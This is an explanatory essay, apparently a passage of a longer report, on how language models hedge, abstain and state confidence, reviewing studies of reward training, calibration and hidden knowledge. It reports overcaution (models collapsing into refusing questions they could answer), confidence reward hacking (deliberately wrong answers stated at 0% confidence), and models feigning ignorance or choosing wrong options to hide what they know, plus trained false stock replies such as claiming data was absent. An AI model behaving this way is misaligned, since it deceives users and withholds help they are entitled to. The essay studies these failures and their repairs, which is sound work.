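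The phrases differed little in the confidence behind them, even though confidence itself ranged widely. Their meanings also shifted from one set of questions to another. Most models ranked the phrases in a fairly stable order, but much of that stability came from counting "no hedge at all" as one of the phrases. Without it, the average rank correlation between question sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reader may learn something from whether models like these hedge, but little from whether they say "possibly" or "probably." Liu and Cohan measured confidence, not correctness, so a model whose phrases matched its confidence perfectly could still be confidently wrong.

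### Caveats about scope and courtesy

All these tests use questions with known answers, but many of the caveats that annoy people come up in discussions where there is no answer key. In a short forum post, *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models* (2026), Caleb Horn reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic often qualified a claim or disagreed with some small part of it, even when the strong version was correct. In his example, Claude Opus 5.5 responded that a claim was wrong if taken literally but that a weaker version was plausible. Horn thought such phrases had little to do with whether the claim was true. He guessed the cause might be training against sycophancy, imitation of how clever people talk, or a reward for "sharpening" the user's point.

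Horn's account is one user's observation. He did not count the caveats, and irritating ones are easier to remember than apt ones. The minor disagreements he describes also need a different test from hedges, because they depend on whether the user was mistaken.

Someone could reply to Horn that a caveat doesn't have to express doubt. Some caveats limit a claim to the cases where it is true. "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" would be false in Denver without the last three words. Other caveats are a courtesy, as when an editor who is quite sure writes "I think this paragraph could go." If researchers counted all of these as failed warnings of error, they would mistake a careful or polite writer for one who hedges by reflex.

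The objection is right about scope. A qualification of scope is part of the claim, and can be judged by asking whether the claim would be false without it. Such qualifications should disappear once the question specifies the scope, and there is some evidence that they do. Radau noticed that a few replies hedged because the question didn't say which scanner it meant. When he told the models to assume a particular machine, the share of such replies fell from 1.7 to 0.07 percent. Safety warnings are a separate case. Sadi and colleagues found them in about 91 percent of answers to questions such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. These warnings are about the danger of the chemicals rather than the reliability of the answer, and would be too common to be useful as a sign of doubt.

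Polite hedging is harder to excuse, because it uses the same words as real doubt. Suppose a system expresses real doubt on 30 percent of its wrong answers and 5 percent of its right ones, a likelihood ratio of 6. If it also adds a polite "I think" to 40 percent of all its answers at random, a reader who can't tell the two kinds of hedge apart sees hedges on 58 percent of wrong answers and 43 percent of right ones, and the ratio falls to about 1.3. The system still expresses all its real doubts and deceives nobody, but its hedges have lost most of their information about which answers are wrong.

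How much a model hedges seems to depend partly on how the user phrases the request. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a high-school student's experiment with three small models, scored hedging from 0 to 4. On factual questions such as who wrote *Hamlet*, the average was 0.07 for the bare question and 0.81 when the prompt invited caveats and nuances. On matters of opinion, the average fell from 2.38 with that invitation to 0.43 when the prompt demanded a straight answer with no qualifiers. Following such instructions isn't a fault, and the experiment didn't measure whether the answers were correct.

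### What badly placed hedges do to a reader

Empty hedges might not harm a reader who discounted every hedge. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people respond. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system, GPT-4.1, picks one and places it where the person can't see. They showed the recordings to 210 adults in Britain and asked whether they would accept each placement or intervene, for example by undoing it or asking for an explanation. The system had chosen the right piece only about 36 percent of the time.

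Each participant saw one version of the system's messages. Some saw the originals, which were often vague, and others saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely. In two further versions, the researchers added hedges to the precise messages. In one, they used the right answers to hedge only wrong placements, about half of them. In the other, they hedged wherever GPT-4.1's own estimate was most uncertain, meaning it had spread its probabilities widely over the available pieces.

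| Messages shown | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With description | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| With description, hedges only on wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| With description, hedges placed by the system's estimate | 60.1% | 50.2% |

When the researchers chose where to hedge, people used the hedges well. Acceptance of the wrong placements that carried a hedge fell from 59 percent with the description alone to 34 percent with the hedge added. With the hedges, participants distinguished right from wrong placements about as well as a separate group who could see the board.

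The system's own estimate was a much worse guide to error. Of the placements it flagged, 69 percent were wrong, compared with about 64 percent of all placements, so it hedged almost regardless of whether a placement was right. Acceptance fell from 57 to 41 percent on the errors it flagged, but also from 87 to 49 percent on the correct placements it flagged. On the errors it missed, acceptance rose from 56 to 62 percent.

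The rise on missed errors suggests that people who are used to hedges may take the absence of one as reassurance, but none of the differences between this version and the description alone was statistically significant. In the version where the researchers placed the hedges, acceptance of unhedged errors fell from 51 to 37 percent, the opposite of what this explanation would predict. There is firmer evidence that the value of hedges depended on where the hedges appeared. People distinguished correct placements from incorrect ones significantly better with well-placed hedges than with the system's own.

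Participants had no way to tell the well-placed hedges from the others, because the wording was the same and Poelitz and colleagues never told them which placements were right. Participants rated the system's apparent confidence at 58.5 out of 100 with the well-placed hedges and 56.6 with the others. Someone who worked with a system for weeks might learn how far to trust its hedges, if its mistakes came to light.

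### Teaching a model to hedge where it wavers

Reflexive hedging in language models is avoidable. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to match a model's hedges to its measured uncertainty. The researchers ask the model each question ten times and measure its confidence in each answer as the share of the other answers that are consistent with it. A fixed table, based on research into how people understand words such as "likely", converts that share into a phrase. An answer gets "likely" for a share between 55 and 70 percent, "unlikely" for one between 20 and 30 percent, and "certain" for one above 90 percent. A second model works the phrase into the sentence, and the researchers then train the original model on its own answers with the hedges added.

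They scored faithfulness on a scale where 1 means the wording matches the model's confidence exactly and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. OLMo2 13B, an open model, scored 0.52 on a set of obscure factual questions before training and 0.78 afterward. Asking it to express uncertainty, without the training, raised the score only to 0.58. The training reduced accuracy by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points on three sets of questions.

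The trained model's answers can read strangely. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the original model named Bruce Beresford without qualification, while the trained model replied that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to have directed it. Still, the user can tell from the trained model's reply that the model has no settled answer, which was not apparent from the original reply.

Eikema and colleagues acknowledge a limit to their method. It matches hedges to how much the model's answers vary, but a model can be consistently wrong. If all ten answers name the same wrong director, the method trains the model to present that answer as certain. How well the hedges track error therefore depends on how often the model's mistakes are inconsistent.

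Tao and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B in a similar way and checked its answers against a key. The AUROC of its ordinary hedges rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on questions drawn from Google searches, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA, where models are wrong much more often. So matching hedges to wavering can make reflexive hedges informative, but the gain varies a great deal with the questions. Both groups taught their models by example. Another method with the same aim is to reward models for accurate numerical confidence.

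### Claude's uncertainty about its own experience

Some hedges concern questions that have no known answer and may never have one. One example appears in the system card, or technical report, that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. When asked about its own experiences, the model often gave replies such as "I genuinely don't know what I am," and it sometimes raised the subject unprompted. Anthropic looked for the source using influence functions, which estimate which training examples contributed most to a given output. It often found material about Claude's character, especially about uncertainty over whether models are conscious. This was not very surprising, since the constitution Anthropic uses in training describes Claude's moral status as uncertain.

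Anthropic partly defends the hedging. It considers doubt appropriate because the model probably can't observe its own internal states reliably. The wording also varied, and the search led to other kinds of training data, which suggests that the model wasn't just reciting a script. But Anthropic called the model's attraction to the topic excessive and "in some cases overly performative," and wrote that it would like to avoid directly training the model to make such statements.

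Whether a model's statement is sincere depends on whether the model would say something else if the facts, or its own estimate of them, were different. Tracing the statement to training data doesn't show that it is insincere, since Claude also learned from training data that Paris is the capital of France. *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?*, a forum post from the same month, distinguishes two ways Claude's habit of expressing uncertainty could have arisen, which could both produce the same words. Training might have rewarded expressions of uncertainty and penalized confident claims. Or the model might have considered Anthropic's reasons for being uncertain, with no penalty for disagreeing, and found them convincing.

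The post offers some evidence for the first account. When asked the same question, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro replied that they did not believe they were conscious. A difference in training is a simpler explanation, though Claude may differ from them in some relevant way. The post also quotes Anthropic's Kyle Fish, who said in an interview that the company wanted Claude to respond with uncertainty that reflects Anthropic's own. He added that Anthropic would want any independent view of Claude's to show as well, but that the answers are "overwhelmingly shaped by how we decide to train them."

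Eleos AI Research interviewed two earlier versions of Mythos Preview 259 times, and Anthropic's system card summarizes the results. The model usually spoke of "something that functions like" a feeling, and whenever it described looking inward, it added that it could not verify whether the description was accurate. That disclaimer may well be true every time, but because it comes with every such description, it can't help anyone tell the accurate ones from the inaccurate ones. It is therefore a reflexive hedge, even if it is warranted. The model also consistently said that it would like to hedge less, which is no easier to verify than its other statements about itself.

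A few of Mythos Preview's statements about itself can be checked. Eleos compared the model's stated preferences among harmless tasks with its later choices and found that the statements only weakly predicted the choices. For example, it stated a preference for creative and complex tasks but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones, so some doubt about its self-descriptions is justified. A researcher could also test whether the model hedges more on the preferences it fails to act on. If it did, its hedges would be informative about at least one part of its inner workings, which would give us slightly more reason to take its hedges about experience seriously.

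## Abstention that does not track ignorance

Unlike a hedged answer, "I don't know" gives the user nothing to check, so its value depends on which questions the system declines. A system's abstentions are *informative* if it would have got those questions wrong.

### Making a system answer what it declined

To test whether a system abstains when it doesn't know the answer, evaluators can make it answer the questions it declined and compare its accuracy on those with its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer. Suppose a chatbot is right on 70 percent of the questions it chooses to answer. If it gets only 10 percent of the declined ones right when told to guess, its abstentions spared the user many errors. If it gets 70 percent of them right, declining the same number of questions at random would have spared the user about as many errors.

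In some systems, abstention does track ignorance. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B learned to reply "unknown" when the documents it had retrieved did not contain an answer. When forced to answer the questions it had declined, it got 10.94 percent right, compared with 53.84 percent of those it had chosen to answer.

Accuracy on the answered questions is easier to measure, but it can't replace this check. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical models. One answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right, while the other answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent of those right. The first isn't necessarily more careful, because the second might also reach 99 percent if it answered only the questions it was surest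 of. The paper therefore compares models only at the same *coverage*, the share of questions answered.

Published scores often omit coverage. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, defines a model's hallucination rate as how often it guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1 percent, on an Artificial Analysis leaderboard that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A model could get a rate of zero by declining every question, so a low rate is no evidence that it declined the right ones.

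Systems also fail to abstain when they should. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) includes 300 questions about features of the video game Minecraft that the game's wiki documented only after the paper's document collection ended. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but one model replied that the item does not exist and would therefore provide 0. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. Letting a model request more searches significantly reduced correct abstentions in 30 of the 40. The extra searches could not have found the missing facts, and they raised accuracy on answerable questions only from 68.5 to 69.3 percent.

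The wording of a conversation can also change how often a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) compares abstention rates when the evidence was neutral and only the preceding conversation changed. OpenAI's gpt-oss abstained 41 points more often when a user insisted on a claim than when there was no such claim. Google's Gemma abstained 32 points less often when a confident earlier reply from the assistant had made the claim. The scoring may explain part of the gpt-oss result, because the insistent user asked the model to confirm the claim, and "I can't confirm that" counted as an abstention.

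### When answering pays

A system trained on reward has a different standard for when to abstain. Let *C* be the reward for a correct answer, *W* for a wrong one and *A* for abstaining, and let *p* be the system's chance of being right. Answering earns *pC* + (1 − *p*)*W* on average, so it beats abstaining when

*pC* + (1 − *p*)*W* > *A*, which means *p* > (*A* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

The fraction on the right is the *answering threshold*. A system that maximizes its reward answers above it and abstains below it.

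| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answering threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.9 | 0.05 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| +1 | −9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The first row is the ordinary benchmark scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticized, under which guessing always improves the expected score. The last row is strict enough that a perfect reward-maximizer would decline a question it had an 80 percent chance of getting right. Under strict scoring, then, fairly high accuracy on declined questions is acceptable as long as it is below the threshold. If it is above, the system is declining questions when answering would earn more expected reward.

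### A small change in reward

By this formula, raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to −0.9 should have a small effect, because the system should decline only questions it has less than a 5 percent chance of answering correctly. Zhang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with TruthRL, a training method that normally gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with abstention rewards from −1 to 0, on three collections of factual questions. At −1 the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9 the share of questions they answered dropped abruptly. Raising the reward further changed that share little, and sometimes increased it.

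The drop alone doesn't prove that training departed from the formula, since a small model may have almost no chance on many obscure questions. The lack of change afterward is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, which extend to a reward of +0.5, give exact coverage for the same model:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering threshold | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
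| −0.5 | 0.25 | 51.7% | 19.5% | 73.9% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50.6% | 19.7% | 72.7% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 47.0% | 23.2% | 72.7% |

A system following the formula would have stopped answering any question it had a 25 to 75 percent chance of getting right. Instead, coverage fell by less than five points on two datasets and rose by almost four on PopQA. A developer could not make the model more cautious by adjusting this reward.

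### How abstention collapses

The training algorithm explains much of this. TruthRL uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model answer each question several times and scores every answer. It then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers that scored above the average more probable and those that scored below it less probable.

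Suppose the model answers a hard question eight times, with five wrong answers and three abstentions. If abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, the adjusted scores are +1.29 for each abstention and −0.77 for each wrong answer. If abstaining earns −0.9 instead, the adjusted scores are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards. The push toward abstaining disappears only at −1, where the gap is zero. This would explain the abrupt drop that Zhang and colleagues found.

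Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, traced how this push can end in a model that declines everything, which they call the "abstention trap":

1. Early in training, the model gets many questions wrong every time. Of the groups that mix abstentions with other replies, most contain only abstentions and wrong answers.
2. In those groups abstaining always scores above average, so the model abstains more.
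3. The same parameters produce the answers to every question, so the habit spreads to questions the model could have answered.
4. Eventually every answer in a group is an abstention. All the scores equal the average, every adjusted score is zero, and the group teaches the model nothing. A correct answer would earn a high score, but the model no longer produces one.

With 64 questions in each training batch, Gao and colleagues' model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. Larger batches made the early loss of accuracy less severe. In their main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with rewards of +1, −1 and 0. It then declined to answer 83.0 percent of Natural Questions and answered only 11.9 percent correctly, down from 23.0 percent before training. Zhang and colleagues used the same model, rewards and question collection, but their trained model answered about half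 the questions. The two groups used different prompts and training settings, so a model's abstention rate can depend heavily on details unrelated to what it knows.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, show that collapse doesn't require GRPO's scaling. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and one might expect it to pull a collapsing model back. Let *a* be the probability that the model answers a question, *v* the log-odds of answering (the logarithm of *a* / (1 − *a*)), *v*₀ the original model's log-odds, and β the strength of the penalty. When the model decides between answering and abstaining, the two forces on *v* are

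push from the reward = *a*(1 − *a*) × expected gain from answering

pull toward the original model = *a*(1 − *a*) × β(*v*₀ − *v*)

The reward for answering well and the pull toward the model's old behavior both contain the factor *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the fraction of the time the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times, so both shrink as the model stops answering.

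In Che and colleagues' analysis, collapse occurs only if answering everything loses points on average, the questions share the parameters that control whether the model answers, and the model produces some abstentions during training. They derive a "collapse law" in which the average reward rises toward zero and the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 over the training time.

A developer watching that reward could mistake collapse for progress. In an invented example, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and declining earns 0. The model gets 95 percent of the easy half of the questions right and 20 percent of the hard half. It averages −1.125 points per question if it answers everything, 0 if it declines everything, and 0.375 if it answers only the easy half. A model that collapses from answering everything to declining everything therefore raises its average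 reward from −1.125 to 0, even though it has stopped answering the easy questions, which were worth answering.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B by making its first word a choice between answering and refusing. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer reliably, and within ten training steps the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time, so its refusals were almost useless as a sign of ignorance. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control run that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, which shows that the penalties on hard questions had caused the model to refuse easy ones.

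A larger model, with seven billion parameters, also collapsed within ten steps. It answered almost nothing for about 6,000 more steps and then began answering again, so the collapse is not always permanent. This was a single run, and Che and colleagues chose the training questions so that answering everything would lose points. They did not test free-form refusals, but Gao and colleagues saw a similar collapse without restricting the model's first word.

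### Repairs

One kind of fix makes the reward for abstaining depend on whether the model can answer the question. If any answer in a group is correct, Gao and colleagues treat the question as within the model's reach and penalize abstaining as much as a wrong answer. If none is correct, abstaining earns +1. Using this reward from the start still left the model too cautious, so they add a first stage in which half the training questions give +1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Groups from that half with only errors and abstentions therefore provide no training signal.

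| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Rewarded only for correct answers | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Rewards of +1, −1 and 0 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Gao and colleagues' method cut wrong answers by more than two-thirds without losing correct ones. But a model trained only for correct answers got 56.3 percent right, so their model could probably have answered some of the questions it declined. They also found that when the whole first stage rewarded only correct answers, the model stopped abstaining and never resumed, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

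*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the push toward abstaining more gradually. It adds 1 − 2*s* to the adjusted score of each abstention, where *s* is the share of attempted answers in the group that were correct. This encourages abstention when most attempts fail and discourages it when most succeed. This method beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 sets of test questions, based on a single training run. The adjustment needs at least one attempted answer in the group, so it can't get a model that has stopped answering to start again.

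A more thorough repair removes abstention from training. Che and colleagues have the model answer every question and report its confidence, and they reward both correct answers and accurate confidence. The operator then withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold. The seven-billion-parameter model ended with 98 percent coverage and 94 percent accuracy on the kind of questions it had stopped answering under the other reward. However, the researchers read its confidence from its internal activations and did not test confidence stated in words.

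Zhang and colleagues propose a simpler fix, which is to train the model only to answer correctly and use a separate confidence estimator to decide which answers to withhold. With an estimator that uses the model's internal activations, the error rate averaged 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's when both answered the same share of questions, and the operator could change that share at any time.

Zhang and colleagues' analysis also suggests that learning to abstain adds little. The original models had wrongly answered 84.3 percent of the questions that TruthRL's models declined. When the team instead withheld the original models' answers based on how much repeated answers differed in meaning, 84.6 percent of the withheld answers were wrong. TruthRL's advantage over that simple method came from answering more questions correctly, not from better choices about which ones to decline.

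### A model rewarded for sounding like a lawyer

A model can also stop giving answers when abstention is not rewarded. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward did not depend on whether the model answered. They then tested the model on 320 new questions from 16 tasks.

| | Before training | After training |
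|---|---|---|
| Share of replies with a usable answer | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when it answered | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |

The rise in accuracy is weak evidence that the model had learned to answer only when it was likely to be right, because it rests on about 35 answers and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 79 percent. On a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy when the model answered fell from 54.2 to 20.0 percent, the latter based on one correct answer out of five.

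The results for individual tasks also suggest that the model did not selectively answer the questions it was good at. Before training, it got 85 percent right on its best task. Afterward, it gave a usable answer to only 10 percent of that task's questions. It answered most often, at 45 percent, on two tasks where it had been right 55 and 60 percent of the time before training. These figures are rough because each task had only 20 questions.

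The model may have run out of tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than declined to answer. The instructions put the answer on the last line, and the researchers cut every reply off at 256 tokens. During training the average reply grew from 136 tokens to about 250, so many replies probably ended before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk called the failure "strategic" in the abstract of an earlier workshop version, but the full paper leaves open whether the model had learned to avoid committing itself or had reached the limit. Testing the same model with a higher limit would settle this.

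The experiment rewarded lawyerly style, so it is not direct evidence about rewarding candor. But a reward for caveats and expressions of doubt could have the same flaw. If the scorer counts them without checking whether the reply answers the question, a long discussion of uncertainty scores at least as well as a short answer with one apt caveat. Sahoo and Shenk's proposed remedies would apply here too: rewarding correct answers, penalizing replies that contain none, and putting the answer first. The reward for correctness also has to be large enough, and they estimate that a bare correct answer would need a bonus of about 2 points to compete with the long replies their model learned to write.

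### Not knowing and not telling

A system that says "I don't know" might know the answer and be withholding it. It can withhold information honestly by refusing openly, for example by saying that it will not explain how to make a poison. If it claims ignorance instead, it deceives the user, who sees the same words that an ignorant system would use.

Developers sometimes train this wording deliberately. Researchers who try to make a model forget dangerous or private material may also teach it what to say when asked about it. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists stock replies for this purpose, including "I'm drawing a blank on that one" and "That hasn't been included in my training data." If the training data did include the material, the second reply is false even if the forgetting worked.

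Economists have studied a similar problem with sellers and company managers. If buyers know that a seller has information and could prove it at no cost, they take silence as a bad sign. When sellers with the best news disclose it, buyers think less of those who stay silent, which gives sellers with the next-best news a reason to disclose too. In the end, only those with the worst news stay silent. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers nevertheless withhold information such as earnings forecasts. In his model, investors can't be sure that a manager has any information, so they can't distinguish a silent manager with bad news from one who has no information.

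The insurance chatbot from earlier could hide exclusions in the same way. Suppose half of all policies exclude flood damage, and a customer asks about one of them. The chatbot says "I don't know" both when it lacks the information and when it knows of an exclusion. If it lacks the information 20 percent of the time, the chance of an exclusion after "I don't know" is 83 percent, and a careful customer would be suspicious. If it lacks the information 80 percent of the time, the chance is only 56 percent, barely above the original 50. Training that makes "I don't know" more common can therefore make withholding harder to notice, even if every added abstention is sincere.

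Forcing a model to answer doesn't reveal whether it knows the answer, because a model that is hiding something can answer wrongly on purpose. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto gives a model a multiple-choice question and records its internal activations at each option. On questions the model is known to answer correctly, the average difference between activations at the right option and at the wrong ones gives a direction. On a new question, Dingeto takes the option whose activations lie furthest along that direction to be the one the model recognizes.

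Across eight open models told to hide what they knew, the method picked out the correct option 70 to 87 percent of the time. On questions the models didn't know, the rate was only 28 to 40 percent, close to the 25 percent expected by chance. When other training had removed the knowledge, the rate fell to about the level for unknown questions. The method can thus often distinguish a model that won't answer from one that can't, though the models in these tests hid their knowledge by choosing wrong options, not by saying "I don't know."

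Judging a single reply is harder than these averages suggest. Dingeto also built a detector to separate hidden answers from unknown ones, and its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.89 on three models trained or altered to hide what they could do. Using the detector requires access to the model's activations and to an earlier version of the model, which an ordinary user doesn't have. Dingeto warns that a model trained to disguise its recognition can defeat the method.

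## Rewarding accurate doubt instead of displayed doubt

Developers can reward only doubt that proves accurate, which is a good reply to the argument that rewarding candor makes it uninformative. A system that reports 70 percent confidence would then score well only if about 70 percent of such claims are true. "I may be wrong" would bring no reward by itself, and a system that attached the same doubt to every answer would lose points.

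### A score that favors the true probability

A *scoring rule* turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. It is *proper* if people get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Glenn Brier proposed the most familiar one in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. The *Brier score* of a claim, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

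Take the chatbot that is 70 percent sure the railway station opened in 1894. If it states a probability of *q*, its expected score is

0.7 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.3 × *q*²

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

The chatbot does best by saying 70 percent. The same holds for any true probability *p*, because the expected score works out to

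(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term penalizes misreporting and is zero when *q* equals *p*. The second depends only on how uncertain the answer is.

The squaring matters because a penalty equal to the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome would train the chatbot to exaggerate its confidence. If it believed an answer was 70 percent likely to be right, it would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70 percent and only 0.30 for saying 100 percent.

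The Brier score also rewards a system for assigning lower confidence to its weaker answers. Suppose a system is right 95 percent of the time on half its questions and 45 percent of the time on the other half. It could give 70 percent confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated, with an average score of 0.21. If it gives 95 percent on the first half and 45 percent on the second, the average improves to about 0.15. A system that can distinguish the two groups therefore scores worse if it hedges every answer equally.

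### Adding the score to the reward for right answers

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built a training method on this idea and called it RLCR, for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. The model reasons about a question, answers it, considers how uncertain the answer is, and states its confidence as a number. Its reward is

correctness − (*q* − correctness)²

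where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 70 percent confidence, a right answer earns 0.91 and a wrong one earns −0.49. A model that honestly reports its chance *p* of being right expects to earn *p*², so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both results.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. For some questions they removed one or both of those paragraphs, so that the model lacked some or all of the facts it needed. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for correctness alone, then trained a separate classifier to judge how likely that model's answers were to be right. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

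| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, six other tests | AUROC, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

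The correctness reward made the model more accurate but left its stated confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR gave nearly the same accuracy and far more reliable confidence. In separate models trained on mathematics, it cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the calibration reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained for correctness to analyze its uncertainty first, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was only 0.09 even when they told it to skip that analysis.

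MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* reports that calibration error fell by up to 90 percent. That figure holds for the questions the model trained on. On the six other tests, the error fell by closer to half, leaving an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on unfamiliar material is often high and that the model can be very confident in two answers that contradict each other.

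Calibration error also overstates the gain for someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer. A model that was right 62.1 percent of the time and gave 62 percent as its confidence in every answer would have almost no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.24. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21. Much of what the model learned, then, was how often it was right overall. It learned less about which answers were wrong, though an AUROC of 0.69 is a real improvement on 0.50.

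RLCR has an advantage over training a model to abstain, where, in Che and colleagues' analysis, the pressure to resume answering fades as the model stops answering. The Brier score pushes the stated confidence *q* toward the true probability *p* with a force of 2(*p* − *q*), which is strongest when *q* is furthest off. A model that has drifted to saying "0 percent" about answers that are often right would therefore get the full correction. But the model also has some control over *p*, which creates a loophole, because it produces the answer as well as the confidence.

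### When a wrong answer at zero confidence pays best

Suppose a system were rewarded only for a low Brier score. An honest attempt at a question with a 70 percent chance of success would incur an average penalty of 0.21. The system could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and accurately reporting 0 percent confidence in it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this *confidence reward hacking* in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

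The correctness term in RLCR exists to prevent it, but only works if it is large enough. Let *k* be the weight on the Brier score:

reward = correctness − *k* × (*q* − correctness)²

RLCR uses *k* = 1. A developer who cared more about calibration might try *k* = 2. On a question that the system has a 30 percent chance of getting right, the expected rewards are:

| | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
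| Best attempt, stated at 30% | +0.09 | −0.12 |
| Deliberate error, stated at 0% | 0 | 0 |

With the doubled weight, deliberate error beats honest effort on every question where the chance of success is below 50 percent.

Tan and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. The score must be proper, and at the lowest possible confidence a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. Checking the lowest confidence is enough because higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one. If a right answer never earns less than a wrong one at the same confidence, a better chance of being right never reduces the expected reward. Here a right answer at 0 percent confidence earns 1 − *k* and a wrong one earns 0, so *k* can be at most 1, which is the value RLCR uses.

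To see whether models exploit the loophole in practice, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards. These are its accuracies on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score, *k* = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier score, *k* = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
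| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With *k* = 2, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. The damage varied greatly between datasets. On one mathematics dataset, the same reward drove accuracy to nearly zero at every difficulty level. On another it made hardly any difference, so a developer who tested only on that one would have missed the problem.

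By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This reply looks humble, and it is perfectly calibrated because none of the answers the model gives a 0 percent chance is ever right. A developer would notice that anything was wrong only by comparing the model's accuracy with that of a model trained for correctness.

Meeting the condition removes the incentive to fail, but training can still go badly for other reasons. One hybrid of the Brier score and a logarithmic score met the condition, yet training with it produced 33 percent accuracy on the easiest problems in the first mathematics collection, compared with 53 percent under the correctness reward.

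### Printing the penalty in the question

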